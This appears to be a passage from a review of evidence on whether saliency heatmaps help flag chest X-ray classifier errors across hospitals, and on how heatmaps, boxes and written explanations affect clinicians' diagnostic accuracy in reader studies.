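Enrichment is in the wrong direction at hospital A and looks useful at hospital B, although the maps are identical. It shows only which finding the model flagged.

The real data contain a similar contrast. About 18% of the NIH test X-rays are labeled with infiltration, compared with 2% in Hanoi. The DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration on 195 Hanoi X-rays, but only 58 in the whole set had it, so at least 70% of these flags were wrong. Their median enrichment was low, at 1.33. These flags alone would make low enrichment look like a sign of error in Hanoi. At the NIH, where infiltration is common, a much larger share of such flags could be right.

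Label quality may also have contributed. Labeling software can miss a finding in a report, so some of the "false" flags at the NIH probably mark real disease and have the maps that real disease produces. This would make the maps for wrong flags look better there than they should.

The X-rays also differ in view. All the Hanoi images are posteroanterior, with the beam entering through the back, while 38% of the NIH test images are anteroposterior, with the beam entering through the front. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this difference a well-documented source of shift between datasets and restricts its comparisons to posteroanterior images. Chapagai and colleagues did not separate the effects of case mix, labels and view.

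The reversal is a reason for caution about transferred detectors in general. In Hanoi, confidence alone reached 0.685. Adding mirror agreement lowered this to 0.669, and adding enrichment lowered it further, to 0.646.

### What local labels could recover

In an exploratory analysis, the team then refitted the detector at each site using local labels. In Hanoi, enrichment now had a positive weight, and a one-standard-deviation increase raised the odds that a flag was right by about 42%. The AUROC rose by only 0.009 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.024). Refitting corrected the direction of the weight but did not make the heatmap clearly useful for checking flags.

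The results were better for missed findings. When the DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its map for that finding tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was absent. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these misses as near misses, where the model detected real evidence but not enough to cross the threshold. The model's confidence already captures most of this information, because a near miss has a probability just below the threshold.

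With detectors refitted on local labels, enrichment still added 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the ViT at Stanford, and 0.024 for the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. These gains depended on strongly negative weights that were absent at the NIH, so a vendor could not have set those weights in advance. A hospital with enough labelled cases to refit the detectors could also use those cases to reset the models' thresholds. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds instead, because the old ones had caused the models to miss nearly all the edema at Stanford.

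### Keeping half of the flags

A hospital might use an error score to decide which flags to show immediately and which to send for extra review. In Hanoi, 656 of the DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were wrong (56.6%). Among the 580 flags with the highest confidence, about 244 were wrong (42.1%). Among the 580 with the highest enrichment, about 292 were wrong (50.3%). A random half would contain about 328 wrong flags.

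At the NIH, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the false-flag share, from 0.636 with no selection to 0.648. Selecting by confidence lowered the share by 6 to 14 percentage points for both models at every site.

Confidence is not a complete safeguard either. In Hanoi, about 168 of the model's 504 correct flags were in the less confident half, so a hospital that discarded that half would lose about a third of the disease the model had correctly flagged.

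### Other summaries and other maps

Enrichment is only one way to summarise a map, and Chapagai and colleagues suggest that other statistics, such as the disagreement between explanation methods, might behave differently. They also did not test any readers, and a radiologist would notice when the heat lies on the wrong lung or follows a tube. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on an automatic check of whether the heat lies in the chest, but weaker evidence against relying on a careful person inspecting the map.

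The ViT results are also limited because the team tested no method designed for transformers. They cite two studies to justify distrusting Grad-CAM on the ViT and using LIME and SHAP instead, but neither gives strong support.

The first study, Panboonyuen (2026), *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, applied Grad-CAM to four CNNs and a ViT on lung CT scans. The abstract states that Grad-CAM was much less faithful on the ViT, but the results section describes ten example slices and concludes that the ViT's maps located tumours most precisely, while the CNNs' maps were often diffuse or misplaced. The paper defines measures of localization, faithfulness and consistency but reports no scores for them, so it does not establish that Grad-CAM is less faithful on a ViT.

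The second study, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), is much larger but used photographs. It tested 13 explanation methods on eight models, including a CNN (ResNet-50), a standard ViT and several newer transformer designs, and ranked the methods by hit rate on each model. The average rank correlation between models was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

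Most of the pairs in this average compare two transformers or hybrids, not a CNN with a transformer. For ResNet-50 and the standard ViT, the published hit rates correlate at about 0.48. Much of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM++, which ranked near the top on ResNet-50 but last on the ViT. Without it, the correlation is about 0.73.

Ordinary Grad-CAM did well on that ViT. Its hit rate was 0.93, compared with 0.98 on ResNet-50 and about 0.61 for random points. The high chance level inflates these scores, but a stricter measure gave a similar result, with 56% of the heat inside the object's outline on the ViT and 58% on ResNet-50, against 18% expected by chance. Nishankar and colleagues took their feature maps from the same point in the ViT as Chapagai and colleagues did, so using Grad-CAM at that layer doesn't inevitably produce weak maps. The task, the training or the small size of many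 findings must also contribute to the weak maps on chest X-rays.

The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness because its main faithfulness score was near zero for every method and could not distinguish between them. Rankings transferred better in an earlier benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which reports that the rankings of most methods did not differ substantially between CNNs and transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives were among the exceptions. The evidence therefore supports a warning about Grad-CAM on transformers better than a general claim that rankings don't transfer.

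Attention-based maps might have done better on the chest X-ray ViT. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found them generally more faithful than other methods on ViTs, especially when they use gradients and combine several layers, as TMME does. TMME has not been tested for its ability to reveal wrong predictions at a new hospital. Attention rollout is at a disadvantage for this task because it ignores which class is being predicted, so a right flag and a wrong flag on the same X-ray would always have the same enrichment.

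## Reader experiments: what explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Chapagai and colleagues checked heatmaps automatically, but several other experiments have tested whether clinicians make better decisions when AI advice comes with an explanation. An explanation that makes people trust the AI more will raise their accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, so experiments need to report the two cases separately. They can also measure how useful people find the explanation, which often doesn't correspond to their accuracy in either case.

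### A biased model and a revealing heatmap

Under US regulatory guidance, developers should make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomized experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, to test whether such review protects patients. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and a report in The Hospitalist describe the study.

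The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73%. Six other cases included a model's ratings, and 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps alongside those ratings.

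Some of the models were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps came from a real model that the team had trained to predict age and then presented as a pneumonia model. The heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which should have been an obvious warning.

| Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
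|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points clinicians lost when using the biased model, and this improvement was not significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients did not have. The two rows don't exactly separate correct advice from incorrect advice, because a standard model also makes mistakes and a biased one is sometimes right.

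Clinicians who saw heatmaps in this study did no worse than those who didn't, but the heatmaps did not help them recognise when to discount the model's rating. People often cite the study as evidence that heatmaps mislead, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. For example, someone who sees bright collarbones on a pneumonia map must realise that the model is responding to age, and then discount its rating. The participants were not radiologists, who might have made that connection more often, and they answered an online survey instead of treating patients.

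### Boxes drawn by radiologists

A US experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant, which was right on six and wrong on two. One group saw local explanations, which put a box around the relevant part of the image, while the other saw global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Three radiologists had prepared all the explanations by hand, so the experiment did not test Grad-CAM or any other heatmap method.

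| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was right, but made no clear difference when it was wrong. Whether the advice was right mattered far more than the type of explanation. Overall accuracy was about 89% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. Harder cases cannot explain this gap, because the X-rays that came with wrong advice were chosen at random.

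Physicians also accepted the advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification, but speed alone doesn't prove it, because a physician who checks the marked spot efficiently would also decide quickly. The experiment also doesn't show that boxes are better than no explanation, because every participant received some kind of explanation.

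When the advice was correct, non-radiologists benefited from boxes only if the assistant reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The boxes were also tighter at high confidence, so either the reported confidence or the precision of the boxes could have caused this pattern.

### Heatmaps against written explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations from a working model on 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were mostly not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The heatmaps were Grad-CAM maps of a DenseNet. A transformer attached to the same DenseNet and trained on radiologists' reports generated the written explanations. The team chose the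 cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI's advice was wrong, people with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. The written-explanation group agreed with the AI in 67.3% of all cases, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. That extra agreement helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, the group was 6.6 points more accurate than the heatmap group.

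Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was, and these ratings explain much of the result for heatmaps. A convincing heatmap can lead the reader to accept wrong advice, while an implausible one can help the reader notice the error. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation "insightful" if it is good and the advice is right, or if it is poor and the advice is wrong, and "deceptive" otherwise. Deceptive heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

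An insightful heatmap combined with an insightful text worked best, beating no explanation by 6.3 points and a heatmap alone by 4.5. An insightful heatmap alone was therefore only about 1.8 points better than none. If an insightful heatmap gains 1.8 points and a deceptive one loses 4.9, about 73% of heatmaps would have to be insightful before showing them helped on average. This is a rough estimate, since the paper elsewhere gives the gain from combined explanations as 4.3 points. Some differences between conditions also lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of combined insightful explanations remained significant.

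The radiologists rated whether the heatmaps made clinical sense, not whether they faithfully showed what the model used. If a model correctly detects pneumothorax from a chest tube, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tube. It would get a poor rating and might lead the reader to reject a correct answer. More faithful heatmaps would therefore not necessarily improve decisions about individual patients.

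The effect of a written explanation also depends on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to a control group without AI or to one of three formats of language-model advice. According to a news summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance, while lists of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

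### Radiologists looking for lung lesions

The most favourable result for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 CheXpert X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All the radiologists saw a model's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap computed from the model.

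Balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points with heatmaps (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). This measure is the average of the share of lesions found and the share of healthy X-rays correctly cleared.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with a lesion correctly identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

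The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, since heatmaps did not help radiologists find more lesions. The published averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 77% with them, or about four more X-rays out of 43.

Senoner and colleagues say heatmaps help because people follow the AI more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong. Factory workers inspecting circuit boards did both in their parallel experiment. The radiologists, however, followed the AI more often with heatmaps even when it was wrong, by 6.9 points, compared with 9.7 points when it was right.

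This general shift helped because the model was usually right. Its published accuracy implies five errors on the 50 X-rays: two missed lesions and three false alarms. The average radiologist with heatmaps therefore gained about 4.4 correct answers on the other 45 X-rays and lost about 0.3 on these five. Five X-rays are too few to show reliably how heatmaps affect decisions when a model is wrong. A hospital whose model makes more errors would gain less, and could be worse off if those errors are missed cancers.

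The gain was larger than the 1.5-point difference between the two groups in Jabbour's study when the model was unbiased. Senoner and colleagues suggest that Jabbour's participants benefited less because they also saw biased models, which may have reduced their trust. The two studies also differed in their tasks and in their participants' training.

### Smaller reader studies from 2026

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) illustrates how much readers can differ. Three radiologists read VinDr-CXR X-rays with boxes from computer-aided detection and later without them. The boxes mark suspected findings but do not explain how a classifier reached its score.

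| Accuracy with boxes / without boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding correctly marked | 83.3% / 69.8% | 99.0% / 82.3% | 85.4% / 63.5% |
| Finding missed by the software | 66.7% / 58.3% | 16.7% / 66.7% | 58.3% / 41.7% |

All three radiologists did better when the boxes were right. When the software had missed a finding, the second radiologist did far worse in the session with boxes, reading two X-rays correctly compared with eight in the session without them. The counts imply that there were only 12 such X-rays. Familiarity with the images may have helped in the later session, but this radiologist also accepted 99% of the correct boxes, which suggests heavy reliance on them. Averaging the results of the three radiologists would hide most of this.

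Many studies cannot isolate the effect of a heatmap. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors read each X-ray unaided and then again with AI heatmaps. Any improvement could come from the heatmap, from the AI's detection of the pneumothorax, or from reading the X-ray a second time.

A brain MRI experiment described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) better separated the effect of the AI's prediction from that of the heatmap. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a smoothed-gradient heatmap. The additional gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

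None of these experiments is reported to have used an attention-based map. Kayser and colleagues used a transformer to generate the texts, but their heatmaps explained the CNN. The three-reader comparison in Munich, which tested TMME, is still the main evidence on how attention-based maps affect people reading chest X-rays.

### What clinicians prefer

In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants ranked the written explanations best, with an average rank of 1.85 out of four, but these explanations also led them to accept the most wrong advice. They ranked heatmaps worst, at 3.11, slightly below advice without any explanation, at 2.98. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the accuracy was the same by design.

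Participants' ratings of individual explanations were somewhat informative. They rated explanations as more useful when their own answer was right. On X-rays where they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they also found heatmaps more useful the worse the radiologists had rated those heatmaps, which fits the idea that an implausible map can expose an error. But participants also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, so a high rating may partly reflect the comfort of having their opinion confirmed.

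In the experiment with hand-drawn boxes, the boxes improved diagnoses when the advice was right, but physicians did not rate that advice as clearly more useful than advice with typical examples. Radiologists did notice the quality of the advice, and the gap between their usefulness ratings for right and wrong advice was about three times as large as among the other physicians.

Trust is an even less direct measure. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), another systematic review, covered seven medical imaging studies. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. More trust is good for patients only if clinicians still reject the AI's mistakes, and a trust questionnaire cannot measure whether they do.

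### The case for showing heatmaps, and the case against

The experiments provide little evidence that heatmaps speed up checking, although supporters expect them to. Radiologists in the lung-lesion study took 10.3 seconds per X-ray with heatmaps and 10.7 without, which was not a significant difference. In Kayser's study, heatmaps raised the average time from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds. The hand-drawn boxes saved about four seconds, but only compared with typical examples, which take longer to study.

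The case for heatmaps is stronger when they are used to discover shortcuts. The Munich readers noticed the model's reliance on chest tubes after seeing many maps, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* argues that such feedback from clinicians helps developers correct a model. Jabbour's participants, by contrast, saw six cases with AI and had to decide about each patient immediately. Most of the harm from the biased model remained even though its heatmaps showed the problem. People who review a large set of maps before a hospital adopts a model are more likely to notice a pattern, and can act on it without overruling the AI at the bedside.

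Critics worry most about false reassurance, where a clinician accepts a wrong prediction because its map looks sensible. The drop of 4.9 points with deceptive heatmaps is the most direct evidence for this, although those cases also include correct advice that people rejected because of a poor map. The lung-lesion study also suggests this, but it included only five wrong predictions. The risk is greater if wrong predictions often come with plausible maps. At the three sites that Chapagai and colleagues studied, heat concentrated in the chest did not reliably indicate a correct prediction.

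*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends that radiologists confirm a finding independently even when the heatmap is in the right place. Doing so would reduce the risk of false reassurance but use up much of the time that heatmaps are supposed to save.
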